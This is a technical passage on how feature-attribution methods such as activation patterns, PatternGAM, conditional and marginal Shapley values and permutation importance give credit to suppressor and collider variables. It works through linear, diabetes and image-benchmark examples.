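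A weight has to both amplify the signal and cancel the noise, and its size does not show how much it does of each. In one of Wilming and colleagues' examples with two sensors, the average signal differs between two conditions at the first sensor but not at the second. The noise at the two sensors has a covariance of −0.30, and the noise at the second has a variance of 0.15. The best classifier gives the second sensor twice the weight of the first. A formula they derived in their theoretical study gives this ratio as minus the covariance divided by that variance, or 0.30/0.15 = 2.

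Haufe and colleagues then simulated an eight-by-eight grid of sensors. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and an unrelated distractor appeared in the upper left and upper right. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 measurements each and trained several linear classifiers. All the classifiers put large weights on the upper right corner, which contained no signal. These false weights were stable across datasets and would have passed a significance test.

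Their remedy converts the weights into an "activation pattern", which describes how strongly each feature reflects the model's output. For a model with one output,

activation pattern ∝ (covariance matrix of the features) × (weights).

The entry for each feature equals its covariance with the output. In the standard linear example, the weights on X and Z are −1 and 1, each divided by 1 + s². X has variance 1 and covariance 1 with Z, so its entry is (−1 + 1)/(1 + s²) = 0. This entry is zero because the output is a multiple of Y + U, which is unrelated to X. Z has variance 2 + s², so its entry is (−1 + 2 + s²)/(1 + s²) = 1. In the training example, the entry for training is −0.25 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.5, which restores the correct sign.

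In the simulation, the patterns had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true location of the signal. The raw weights had a correlation of 0.44 without a penalty on large weights, and 0.65 or 0.76 with one, depending on the type of penalty. The penalties improved the correlation but did not remove the false weights, and Haufe and colleagues argue that having few non-zero weights does not make a model easier to interpret.

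They also tested the conversion on five minutes of electrical recordings from a person resting with closed eyes. The true sources were unknown, but the results could be checked against physics, because a single source in the brain should produce a smooth pattern on the scalp. The best-fitting single sources correlated at 0.96 to 0.98 with the activation patterns, but at only 0.27 to 0.56 with the weights. The sources found from the patterns also lay where earlier research had located the brain's resting rhythms.

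### What the pattern cannot show

For ordinary least-squares regression, the activation pattern is proportional to each feature's covariance with the target. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst could therefore get the same answer by examining the features one at a time, without fitting the full model. In their simulation, these covariances located the signal as well as the patterns did. The two methods give somewhat different results for models with penalties or other measures of error, and the pattern remains useful when no target is available.

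It follows that the pattern misses whatever features reveal only in combination. In the earlier example where the target is whether two coins differ, neither coin has any covariance with the target, so both get an entry of zero. Martin and Haufe use a product of two features to argue that one-at-a-time importance is not enough. (Their version gives the features the values 0 and 1, for which each feature is in fact related to the product, but the argument holds with −1 and 1.)

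The model may also need a feature whose entry in the pattern is zero. In the standard example with s² = 1, removing X would cut the explained variance from 1/2 to 1/3, which matters to an engineer deciding which sensors to maintain.

A non-zero entry in the pattern does not identify a cause either. If two brain processes tend to occur together, the pattern for one will also highlight sensors that record the other. Associations created by selection, such as the one between gallbladder disease and diabetes among hospital patients, also produce non-zero entries. The pattern also depends on how well the model removes noise, because any noise left in the output shows up in the pattern at the sensors that record it.

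### Additive models

An additive model replaces each weighted feature of a linear model with a curve learned from data. The prediction, sometimes after a transformation such as log-odds, is the sum f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, and some versions add functions of pairs of features. Many people regard these models as interpretable by design because an analyst can plot each curve. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, show that these models have the same weakness as linear models. A feature unrelated to the target can have a steep curve because the model uses it to remove noise from another feature.

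PatternGAM extends the activation pattern by replacing each feature with its curve, fᵢ(xᵢ). The entry for a feature is the covariance of fᵢ(xᵢ) with the model's total, divided by the variance of that total. Since the curves can have very different scales, the method also fits each curve to the target on its own, as bᵢfᵢ(xᵢ) + dᵢ. If the curve has no association with the target, bᵢ is zero and the corrected curve is flat. PatternGAM identified the relevant pixels significantly better than popular attribution methods on XAI-TRIS, a set of artificial images in which those pixels are known.

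In slides about the work, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2026) apply it to predicting deaths in the MIMIC-IV hospital records. One feature has a clear curve in the full model but is uninformative on its own, which makes it a suppressor in Horst's sense. Another is somewhat informative on its own, but the full model uses it in the opposite direction, much as the regression did with training. A third is informative on its own, but the full model hardly uses it.

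With real records, a change of direction does not prove collider bias. In the treatment example above, the coefficient also changed when sex entered the model, and the full model was right. PatternGAM can also miss an association, because it only rescales the curve from the full model. If that curve is a straight line but the feature's own relation to the target is U-shaped, the fitted bᵢ can be zero. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) applies a similar idea to explanations of individual predictions from non-linear models in general.

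## Shapley values computed from conditional expectations

In the standard linear example with s² = 1, X and Z together explain half the variance of Y, although X alone explains none. Shapley values are a popular way to divide such a total between features. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in game theory in 1953 as a fair way to split a payoff that several players earn together. In machine learning, the players are the features, and the payoff is a prediction or a measure of accuracy.

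### An average over orders

Suppose we reveal the features one at a time and record how much the payoff changes with each. The change a feature makes depends on what we already know, so *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes the Shapley value as a feature's expected contribution when the order is random. Many orders put the same set of features before feature j. Grouping them gives the usual formula,

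φ(j) = sum over S of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and j) − v(S)],

where n is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that leaves out j, |S| is the size of that set, and v(S) is the payoff when we know only the features in S. The factorials count the ways to arrange the features before and after j. With two features, each of the two orders has a weight of 1/2. With three, the weight is 1/3 when nothing else is known, 1/6 for each of the other two features known alone, and 1/3 when both are known.

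Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, list three rules that no other way of dividing the full payoff satisfies together:

- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set receive the same credit.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set receives zero.
- Additivity: the credit for the sum of two payoffs is the sum of the credits.

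The dummy rule is weaker than the statistical association property. It guarantees zero attribution only to a feature that adds nothing to any set of features, so a feature that is useless on its own can still receive credit.

Explaining one prediction requires v(S) to be a prediction based only on the features in S. Conditional Shapley values use E(Y | features in S), the average of the target among cases with the same values for those features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced the widely used SHAP scores and defined them with the model's output in place of Y. According to *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for computing conditional Shapley values, "conditional" is now the common name for this version. "Marginal" Shapley values, the subject of the next section, average over the features outside S as if they were independent of those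 in S.

If the model is the best possible one, using the target or the model's output gives the same result. The best prediction of Y from X and Z is (Z − X)/2. Given Z, the average of X is Z/3, so the average of this prediction is (Z − Z/3)/2 = Z/3. This is also the best prediction of Y from Z alone.

### Where the credit to X comes from

The formula needs four values: E(Y) = 0, E(Y | X) = 0, E(Y | Z) = Z/3 and E(Y | X, Z) = (Z − X)/2.

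| Order | Change when we learn X | Change when we learn Z |
|---|---|---|
| X, then Z | 0 | (Z − X)/2 |
| Z, then X | Z/6 − X/2 | Z/3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | Z/12 − X/4 | 5Z/12 − X/4 |

For a case with X = 2 and Z = 3, the prediction is 0.5. X receives −0.25 and Z receives 0.75.

When X comes first, it changes nothing, as it should, since X and Y are independent. All of its credit comes from the order in which Z is already known, where the comparison conditions on the common effect. We can rewrite this credit as −(X − Z/3)/4. Z/3 is the expected value of X given Z, so X's credit is half its regression coefficient of −1/2, multiplied by the amount by which X exceeds that expectation.

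Wilming and colleagues derived the conditional Shapley value of a suppressor in a classification problem with two features and correlated noise. It equals half the suppressor's weight times the difference between the suppressor's value and its expected value given the other feature. It is zero for every case only if the noise is uncorrelated, in which case the suppressor does not help the model classify.

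Among cases with the same X, the mean credit to X is −X/6, so a plot of X's Shapley values against X slopes downwards, as it would for a feature that lowers Y. If an analyst averages the absolute values to get one global score per feature, X's score is a third of Z's.

The separate terms of a Shapley value contain more information than their sum. In *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, Ma and Tourani (2020) studied measures of accuracy that a set of features maximises only if it gives the correct probabilities for the target. With these measures, a term is zero exactly when the feature and the target are independent given the features already known. They proved that in a faithful diagram, a direct cause or direct effect of the target has no zero terms. Another cause of the target's effect, such as X, has at least one, even though the best predictor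 needs it. If a feature's term is zero when nothing is known but nonzero once Z is known, that is evidence of a common effect. The Shapley value hides this pattern because it averages the two terms.

### Shares of explained variance

A global version defines v(S) as the share of the target's variance that the best model using only the features in S can explain. Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, estimate these shares by fitting a separate model to each set of features they examine. Refitting does not guarantee that X gets a Shapley value of zero, even though a model with X alone explains nothing.

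It does so in only one of the two orders. Z alone explains 1/3 of the variance and the pair explains 1/2, so the share of X is

½ × 0 + ½ × (1/2 − 1/3) = 1/12,

and that of Z is 5/12. X receives a sixth of all the credit.

The fraction grows if X has a larger influence on Z. Let Z = wX + Y + U, where w is the weight of X. Z alone then explains 1/(w² + 1 + s²) of the variance, while the pair still explains 1/(1 + s²), because a model that knows X can subtract wX exactly. X therefore receives

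½ × w² / (w² + 1 + s²)

of all the credit.

| Weight w of X in Z (s² = 1) | Explained by Z alone | Explained by X and Z | Fraction of all credit that X receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 50% | 17% |
| 2 | 17% | 50% | 33% |
| 5 | 4% | 50% | 46% |
| 10 | 1% | 50% | 49% |

As w increases, Z alone becomes almost useless for predicting Y, because nearly all of its variation comes from X. Neither feature then predicts anything without the other, so the symmetry rule splits the credit equally. X therefore appears more important as it adds more noise to Z. A single unrelated feature can receive at most half the credit, but several can receive more in total. If four unrelated features all enter Z with very large weights, the model needs all five features to predict anything. Each receives a fifth of the credit, so the four unrelated features together receive 80%.

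*Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) gives an example in which it would be wrong to ignore every term where other features are known. Doing the homework adds four points to a student's exam result and attending a review session adds two, but students who did the homework tend to skip the session. Students average three points whether or not they attended, so attendance alone explains none of the variance. Homework alone explains 2.25 units of variance and the pair explains 3, which gives attendance a Shapley share of 0.375, or an eighth of the total. Attendance does raise the result, but attendees are less likely to have done the homework, and the two effects happen to cancel when homework is unknown, which makes the example unfaithful to its diagram in the sense used earlier.

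König and colleagues propose splitting a feature's score into what it explains alone, what comes from interactions between features, and what comes from dependence between them. Attendance and X each explain nothing alone, and their scores come entirely from dependence. The split shows that the score should not be read as a relation between one feature and the target, but it does not distinguish the review session, which helps, from X, which has no effect on Y.

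### A large breakfast that appears protective

In the diabetes example of Martin and Haufe, described in the first section, carbohydrate from breakfast and diabetes both raise blood glucose. The probability of diabetes given both measurements is

1 / (1 + exp(−0.4 × (G − 0.4C − 109.3))),

where G is the glucose reading and C is the carbohydrate in grams. Each extra gram has to be offset by 0.4 units of glucose to keep the probability the same.

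Given only a reading of 135, the probability of diabetes is 37%, up from 15% in the population. The table shows the probability when breakfast is also known, and each feature's share of the change from 15%.

| Carbohydrate at breakfast | Probability of diabetes | Credit to glucose (points) | Credit to breakfast (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 g | 99.6% | +53.3 | +31.3 |
| 60 g | 66% | +36.5 | +14.6 |
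| 90 g | 1.6% | +4.3 | −17.7 |

An attribution of −17.7 points to a 90-gram breakfast looks like evidence that large breakfasts protect against diabetes. Even the average breakfast of 60 grams receives a positive attribution, because a reading of 135 leads us to expect about 74 grams. A smaller breakfast than expected makes diabetes a more likely explanation of the reading.

Martin and Haufe computed conditional Shapley values for 10,000 simulated patients and found the same pattern, in which high carbohydrate values receive negative credit. The term for adding breakfast when no other feature is known is zero for every patient.

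### A real risk factor with the wrong sign

Collider bias can also change the sign of the attribution for a feature that affects the target. In another simulation by Martin and Haufe, body mass index (BMI) raises the risk of diabetes, from 12% at a BMI of 25 to 27% at a BMI of 35. BMI and diabetes both raise two measurements, current blood glucose and average blood sugar. When a model predicts diabetes from all three features, the conditional Shapley values for high BMI are mostly negative, so a reader could conclude that being overweight prevents the disease.

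Their equations let us trace the sign for a single patient, such as one with a BMI of 35, a glucose reading of 125 and an average-sugar value of 18.5 on the simulation's scale.

| Already known | Weight | Probability of diabetes before learning BMI | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 13% | 27% | +14 |
| Glucose | 1/6 | 7% | about 0% | −7 |
| Average sugar | 1/6 | 54% | about 0% | −54 |
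| Both | 1/3 | 42% | about 0% | −42 |

The weighted sum is about −20 points. Only the term with nothing else known has the right sign, and the other three outweigh it.

The average-sugar row shows why. In the simulation, average sugar is 5, plus 10 if the patient has diabetes, plus 0.01 times the square of BMI, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. A value of 18.5 leaves 13.5 to account for. A BMI of 35 accounts for 12.25, and the remaining 1.25 is far less than the 10 that diabetes would add. A BMI of 20 accounts for only 4, leaving 9.5, so a patient with that BMI and the same average sugar would almost certainly be diabetic. The regression of skill on training and pay reversed the effect of training in the same way.

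Martin and Haufe plotted the terms separately and found that the term for BMI alone was positive, while the terms with glucose or average sugar known were negative over part of the range. They chose the equations by hand, so the example shows that a sign can flip but not how often this happens with real patients.

A second common effect makes the problem worse. With one common effect, half of all orders place X before it. With two, only a third of the orders place BMI before both, which is the weight in the first row of the table. With k common effects, the fraction is 1/(k + 1), however many other features the model has. If a dataset includes many symptoms and test results that are all consequences of the disease, the comparison that is free of collider bias gets little weight.

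### Why better estimation does not help

Conditional Shapley values are difficult to estimate because each subset of features needs its own conditional expectation, and twenty features have more than a million subsets. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) notes that estimating these expectations is not straightforward for general data and models. Aas, Jullum and Løland developed estimators for dependent features in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019). They did so because a popular approximation assumed independence, which they found could give very wrong explanations even for a linear model. The credit to X may look like an error of this kind.

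The true value for X, like its regression coefficient, is not zero. Williamson and Feng define their measure as a property of the population, independent of the estimation algorithm, and for X it equals 1/12. Martin and Haufe trained their breakfast models on three million simulated cases, so sampling error is small.

Confidence intervals do not reveal the problem either. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) provides intervals for a global conditional score that is zero only if a feature adds nothing to any set. For the best model in the standard example, X again scores 1/12. If the conditional distributions were known exactly, the standard error with 500 cases would be about 0.005, so the estimate would be nearly 16 standard errors from zero. In Gnasso's simulations, the 95% intervals for two features with a correlation of 0.9 contained the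 true value only 73% and 68% of the time, and a larger sample did not fix this. Correcting this estimation problem would give a more reliable interval around the same nonzero value.

If X is removed from the model, the best remaining model predicts Z/3. If the analyst still computes a credit for X from this model's output, X receives X/6, because it helps to predict Z and therefore the output. In the case with X = 2, the credit changes from −0.25 to +0.33, although the model no longer uses X. Kumar and colleagues describe a dispute over whether such indirect credit is paradoxical or useful, for instance in detecting a stand-in for a protected characteristic. Leaving X off the list of features as well removes its credit, but the model is still less accurate without it.

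No estimator can settle what the credit to X means, because a different diagram can produce exactly the same data. Suppose that X raises Z by one unit per unit, and that Y is now an effect of both:

Z = X + V

Y = (Z − X)/2 + noise,

where V has variance 2 and the noise has variance 1/2. All the variables are normal, and their variances and correlations are the same as in the standard example, so every conditional expectation and every Shapley value is the same too. In this version, though, raising X while holding Z fixed really does lower Y, and two effects of X cancel, as they did in the example of intelligence and boredom. The negative coefficient behind the Shapley value describes a real effect under this diagram and collider bias under the original one. The exact cancellation makes the second diagram less plausible, but a larger sample cannot rule it out.

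## Marginal SHAP, permutation importance and other model-based scores

Conditional Shapley values credit X because they use the dependence between X and Z to fill in missing features. A method that ignores this dependence can give X even more credit. The model learned during training to subtract X from Z, and a method that measures only how the model responds to its inputs will reflect that subtraction. Martin and Haufe therefore treat suppression and collider bias as two aspects of one phenomenon.

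### Credit from the fitted model

Marginal Shapley values replace missing features with values drawn from the whole dataset, regardless of the features already known. For a linear model, each feature's credit is then its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. In the standard linear example with s² = 1, the best model is (Z − X)/2 and both averages are zero. For the case with X = 2 and Z = 3, the two versions give:

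| | Credit to X | Credit to Z | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Marginal | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The conditional version gives X no credit when X comes first, but the marginal version gives it −1 in both orders. With X = 2 and Z drawn from the whole dataset, the average prediction is (0 − 2)/2 = −1, so the credits for the separate orders no longer show that X is useless on its own. X's global score, the average absolute credit over all cases, is 58% of Z's under the marginal version, compared with a third under the conditional version.

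Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the cases and measures how much the model's error grows. The best model has a mean squared error of 0.5. Shuffling X raises it to 1 and shuffling Z raises it to 2, so their importances are 0.5 and 1.5. An error of 1 is no better than always guessing the average of Y, but a model retrained without X would have an error of 0.67. Permutation importance therefore overstates what we would lose by not measuring X.

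For the best linear model, a feature's permutation importance equals twice its squared weight times its variance, and this importance has no upper limit. If Z contains 5X instead of X, the importance of X is 12.5, even though the target's variance is 1.

### The case for marginal values and its cost

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that marginal values are the right ones for explaining a model. They distinguish a person's actual features from the numbers entered into the program. Those numbers cause the output, regardless of how the actual features affect one another. Changing one input does not change the others, so the analyst should average the missing inputs over their unconditional joint distribution. Software often labels the resulting scores "interventional", but the only intervention is on the program's inputs.

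In their example, two features always have the same value, which is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The model outputs the first feature and ignores the second. When both are 1, the conditional version gives the second feature a credit of 1/4, and the marginal version gives it zero. The original SHAP paper defined its scores conditionally but used marginal averages as an approximation. By this argument, the marginal averages were the right choice, and the later estimators for dependent features made the scores worse.

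Janzing and colleagues also compared the two versions using linear models on simulated data and smartphone sensor readings. They checked how close each version came to the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average, and the marginal version came closer. This is weak evidence, because marginal Shapley values for a linear model are equal to that product. Their stronger argument is that the marginal version never gives credit to a feature the model ignores. That guarantee does not help with X, because the best model uses X.

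Marginal averages evaluate the model on some combinations of inputs that rarely or never occur. In the diabetes example, a 110-gram breakfast and a glucose reading of 85 are each plausible. But healthy patients who ate that much would average 129, and fewer than one in 100,000 of them would have a reading as low as 85. Shuffling the breakfasts can still pair a healthy patient's reading of 85 with a 110-gram breakfast. A linear model extends its straight line to such cases, but a more flexible model may predict anything because the training data don't constrain its predictions there.

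Kumar and colleagues give an example in which one feature is the product of two others, so almost any replacement value breaks that relationship. They also describe work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated illegally on real cases but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that a popular SHAP method uses, so the explanations made the models look fair.

Marginal and conditional values agree in general only when the features are independent. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose a ten-item checklist so that studies report choices such as which of the two they used. They cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

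### Common methods on a two-feature problem

Wilming and colleagues derived what a range of popular methods would report on a simple problem. The target Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the two features are

X₁ = Y + N₁ and X₂ = N₂,

where N₁ and N₂ are normal noise with variances s₁² and s₂² and correlation c. X₂ is unrelated to the target, but it carries information about the noise in X₁. The best classifier predicts +1 when w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ is positive, with

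w₂ / w₁ = −c s₁ / s₂.

Only the sign of the total matters, so the weights can have any scale. Wilming and colleagues chose one where w₁² + w₂² = 1. With c = 0.8 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the weights are 0.703 for the informative feature and −0.711 for the suppressor. The suppressor has the larger absolute weight, so keeping only the top-ranked feature would discard the informative one. The table shows the results of applying the methods to this setting.

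| Method | What it measures | Informative feature | Suppressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in output per unit of the feature | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| LIME | Weights of a linear model fitted to the output near one case | Proportional to 0.70 | Proportional to −0.71 |
| Partial dependence and marginal SHAP | Average output with the feature set to a given value | Slope 0.70 | Slope −0.71 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradient added up along a line from a reference input | 0.70 per unit | −0.71 per unit |
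| Counterfactual explanation | Smallest change that reaches the decision boundary, starting from X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 0 | −0.49 | +0.50 |
| Pixel flipping | Rise in squared error with the feature's weight set to zero | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Permutation importance | Rise in squared error after shuffling | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Activation pattern | Covariance between the feature and the output | Positive | 0 |
| M-plot | Average output among cases with the same value | Rising curve | Flat line |
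| FIRM | Standard deviation of the M-plot's values | Positive | 0 |

(For integrated gradients, the paper prints a formula with squared values. The entry here follows from the method's definition, and the suppressor gets credit under both.)

All the methods down to permutation importance depend on how the output responds to altered inputs, whether or not real cases vary that way. The last three measure how the output varies with a feature across real cases. The best classifier's output is w₁(Y + N₁ − (c s₁/s₂)N₂). The subtraction removes exactly the part of N₁ that is related to N₂, so the output is independent of X₂, even though changing X₂ alone would change it.

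The methods that give the suppressor zero also fail in some cases. In the example of Janzing and colleagues, the M-plot for the ignored feature rises as steeply as the one for the feature the model uses, because the two features are always equal. Like activation patterns, M-plots also miss features that matter only in combination, such as the two coins. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that M-plots can mislead when features interact, and restrict their analysis to a linear problem.

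They also analysed Shapley values based on explained variance, but their figures are not comparable with the shares in the previous section. They scale the weight vector to length one, then calculate the value of a set by multiplying each feature's weight by its correlation with the target and adding the results. If they refit the model for each set, the suppressor's share in the setting above is −0.11. With ordinary least squares it is +0.11, since adding a feature cannot reduce the variance that the best model explains. The matching size is a coincidence. If they instead use the two-feature model's weights throughout, the suppressor's share is zero, which they count as a success. This follows from their definition, because the suppressor's correlation with the target is zero.

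### Benchmarks with known answers

Developers often judge an attribution method's "faithfulness" by removing the features it ranks highest and checking how much the model's performance drops. This test favors methods that credit suppressors. In the standard example, replacing X with its average raises the squared error from 0.5 to 0.75, so a method that gave X zero attribution would look worse than one that credited it.

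An alternative is to create data in which the informative features are known. Wilming and colleagues built such a benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI*, before deriving the formulas above. It uses small images with the same layout as the simulated sensor grid described earlier, with one corner containing only signal and another only an unrelated distractor. They added correlated noise to every pixel and generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths. They then trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each dataset. At the highest signal strength, the classifiers were almost always right.

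The researchers scored each method by how often it ranked a pixel with signal above a pixel without signal, so a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Methods | Result at the higher signal strengths |
|---|---|
| Activation patterns, two extensions of them to neural networks, FIRM | Close to 1 at the highest strength |
| SHAP, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), Deep Taylor decomposition | Moderate |
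| LIME, permutation importance | About 0.6, with little gain from a stronger signal |

LRP and Deep Taylor decomposition pass credit backwards through a neural network, layer by layer. The SHAP version in this test accounted for correlations between features, so its errors did not come from ignoring them. Permutation importance and LRP gave more credit to the corner with only the distractor than to the corner with only the signal.

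The activation pattern's success here was predictable, because it estimates exactly the quantity that the benchmark defines as correct. For the extensions to neural networks, the explanation of a single image closely matched the average explanation over all images and barely resembled the image itself. This suggests that the extensions mainly describe the training data as a whole.

### A remedy for non-linear models

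*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* introduces PatternLocal, which applies the idea of the activation pattern to one prediction at a time. The method starts with a linear approximation of the model near the case being explained, such as the one LIME produces. It then calculates the approximation's output for the training cases, gives more weight to those near the case being explained, and reports each feature's covariance with that output, divided by the output's variance.

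The paper illustrates this with three independent hidden variables A, B and D. The features are

X₁ = A + D, X₂ = B − D and X₃ = D,

and the target is the sign of A × B. X₃ is unrelated to the target, but the model needs it to remove D from the other two features. The best score is (X₁ − X₃)(X₂ + X₃), and its gradients with respect to the three features are B, A and A − B. For a case with A = 2 and B = −1, these are −1, 2 and 3, so the suppressor has the largest. The linear approximation is −X₁ + 2X₂ + 3X₃, which simplifies to −A + 2B. D has cancelled out, so X₃ has no covariance with the output, and PatternLocal gives it zero.

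That calculation uses covariances from the whole dataset, but PatternLocal gives more weight to nearby cases. X₁ is a common effect of A and D, so favouring cases with similar X₁ conditions on that effect, and X₃ is again associated with the output within the neighbourhood. Suppose A, B and D are normal with variance 1, and the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each feature. For the same case, the scores for X₁, X₂ and X₃ are then proportional to −1, 3 and 2. In a very small neighbourhood, the scores become proportional to the gradients that PatternLocal started from. The method therefore needs a neighbourhood wide enough to preserve the features' ordinary correlations, but narrow enough for the linear approximation to hold.

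In the paper's simulation of this example, the suppressor's score was almost zero. The paper also tested PatternLocal on the XAI-TRIS images, which show Tetris-like shapes on a noisy background. In half of the scenarios the noise is smooth, so background pixels near a shape can act as suppressors. PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other methods on most of the non-linear tasks. The exception was the task with moved and rotated shapes on smooth noise, where it beat the other attribution methods but was no better than two simple edge-detection filters, and sometimes worse. The filters, which don't use the model, do well because the shapes have sharp outlines. They failed on examples from a set of brain scans with artificial lesions, which lack clear edges.

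For these results, the researchers tuned every method's settings, including PatternLocal's, to match the known answers on separate validation images. This makes the comparison fair, but a user with real data has no known answers to tune against. PatternLocal also needs training cases similar to the one it explains, and it needs a given position to mean roughly the same thing in every image.

### Bright pixels and watermarks

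The success of edge filters suggests that attribution methods may respond to what stands out in an image, whether or not the model has learned anything about it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and a translucent watermark. They trained neural networks in three settings:

- Informative: 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark.
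- Balanced: half of each had it, so it was unrelated to the animal but could act as a suppressor where it covered one.
- Absent: no training image had it.

The networks in the informative setting learned to use the watermark. Their probability of ranking a random dog image above a random cat image was 0.92 on similar test images but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was balanced.

The researchers then applied five attribution methods to the same test images with and without the watermark. In all three settings, the watermarked area received about twice the image's average importance when the watermark was present, and about the average when it was absent. Across the three settings, the watermark's presence in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative or balanced in training explained only 2% or 3%.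 The watermark received more importance in networks trained without watermarks than in the others.

Brightness accounts for part of this. When the researchers reversed the colour encoding so that dark pixels had high values, the networks were just as accurate as before, but three of the five methods gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. For one of the three, integrated gradients, this happened only in the informative and balanced settings. With a black reference image, integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's value by an average gradient, so a pixel stored as 0 gets no credit whatever the network has learned. This may explain why brightness affects the method's scores.

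Clark and colleagues conclude that suppression plays only a minor role in these tasks. However, the experiment is a weak test of suppression, because the watermark did little harm and so left little for a suppressor to correct. On balanced test images, networks that had never encountered the watermark scored 0.87, and those trained on balanced images scored 0.89. The study also used only one type of network and the methods' default settings. It does show that a highlighted watermark is not evidence that the network relied on it.

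### Adding a separate test of association

As a simpler safeguard, Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping an attribution only if the feature also passes a statistical test of association with the target. Clark and colleagues note that combining such tests with a model can distinguish suppressors from informative features that the model uses. In the standard example, X would have a large marginal Shapley value but no association with Y, so the analyst would identify it as a suppressor.

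The safeguard would wrongly reject both coins, and it does not correct a wrong sign. In the earlier example of training, skill and pay, training passes the test because it is associated with skill, but its weight in the model is −0.25. Its marginal Shapley value would still be negative for a worker with above-average training, as if that training were evidence of low skill.

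## Whether credit to an unrelated feature is a mistake

In the standard linear example, the best model subtracts X from Z, so most attribution methods give X credit even though X is unrelated to the target. Some researchers call this credit a false positive, while others regard it as a correct description of the model.

### The argument that the credit misleads

Haufe and colleagues hold that checking models, making scientific discoveries and choosing what to change in the world all depend on the statistical association property. A method that credits suppressors therefore cannot reliably be used for these purposes.

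A method with this property gives no credit to a feature that is unrelated to the target on its own, but it may also give zero to an associated feature. Even a method that gave every feature zero would have the property. Haufe and colleagues therefore treat it as necessary for a good explanation, but not sufficient.

Their evidence about purposes comes mainly from published examples. The paper that introduced LIME describes a doctor who receives a prediction of flu and the symptoms that led to it, then decides whether to trust the model. The doctor can do this only by comparing the listed features with what is known about flu. In the blood-glucose example, a doctor who knows that one breakfast is unrelated to diabetes might reject the best possible model because breakfast gets a large score.

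The claim that every purpose requires an association is easier to challenge, because a developer who wants to remove unused inputs only needs to know which inputs the model uses. Haufe and colleagues accept that this question is legitimate, and say that no single explanation can answer it together with a regulator's question about discrimination and a physician's question about biology.

### The argument that the model uses the feature

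Changing the value of X changes the model's output, and removing X makes the predictions less accurate. On this view, an explanation of the model that left out X would be false.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?*, by Chen, Janizek and colleagues, lists several defenders of this position, including Janzing and colleagues. The paper recommends marginal Shapley values for most applications, where the aim is to explain the model, and conditional ones for scientific discovery. To test the first recommendation, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They ranked each applicant's features by each kind of Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

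This result largely follows from the definition, because in a linear model a feature's marginal value is exactly the change in output from setting that feature to its average. The test also measures only predicted risk, so it does not show that an applicant who made those changes would be less likely to default.

Changing an input can also have a different effect from changing the feature it records. Here the output depends on the number entered for breakfast, but not on how much the patient actually eats. For the patient with a glucose reading of 135, entering a breakfast of 90 grams instead of 60 and leaving the reading alone lowers the predicted probability of diabetes from 66% to 1.6%. If the patient had actually eaten 90 grams, the reading would have been 147 and the prediction would still have been 66%.

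A score based on changed inputs can also be positive when the feature contributes nothing to accuracy. In an example from Ewald and colleagues, a model outputs the difference between two identical features that are unrelated to the target. Its output is always zero on real cases, but shuffling one of the features raises the squared error from 1 to 3, so that feature's permutation importance is 2.

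### The Markov blanket

Research on feature selection gives a better reason to keep X. The Markov blanket of a target is the smallest set of features that, once known, makes the target independent of all the others. According to *Causality-based Feature Selection* (2019), Koller and Sahami brought the idea to feature selection in 1996. In a faithful diagram, the blanket consists of the target's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects.

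Every path to the target arrives through a direct cause or a direct effect. By the path rules, knowing a direct cause blocks any path that arrives through it. Knowing a direct effect blocks paths that leave it along an outgoing arrow, but opens paths that reach it from another cause. To block those, we must also know the other cause.

In the lung cancer example from *A Unified View of Causal and Non-causal Feature Selection* (2018), the cancer's Markov blanket contains smoking and genetics as causes, coughing and fatigue as effects, and allergy as another cause of coughing. Allergy does not affect cancer, but a cough is weaker evidence of cancer in someone who has an allergy. *Massively-Parallel Feature Selection for Big Data* (2017) explains that when some variables are unmeasured, the blanket can extend further because it includes every feature connected to the target by a path on which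 all the variables in between are colliders.

The theorem justifies using X as an input to the model, but not interpreting X's score as evidence of a link with the target. *Markov Blanket Discovery using Minimum Message Length* (2021) points out that being in the Markov blanket does not show how a feature is connected to the target. For example, smoking, coughing and allergy all belong to the blanket for different reasons.

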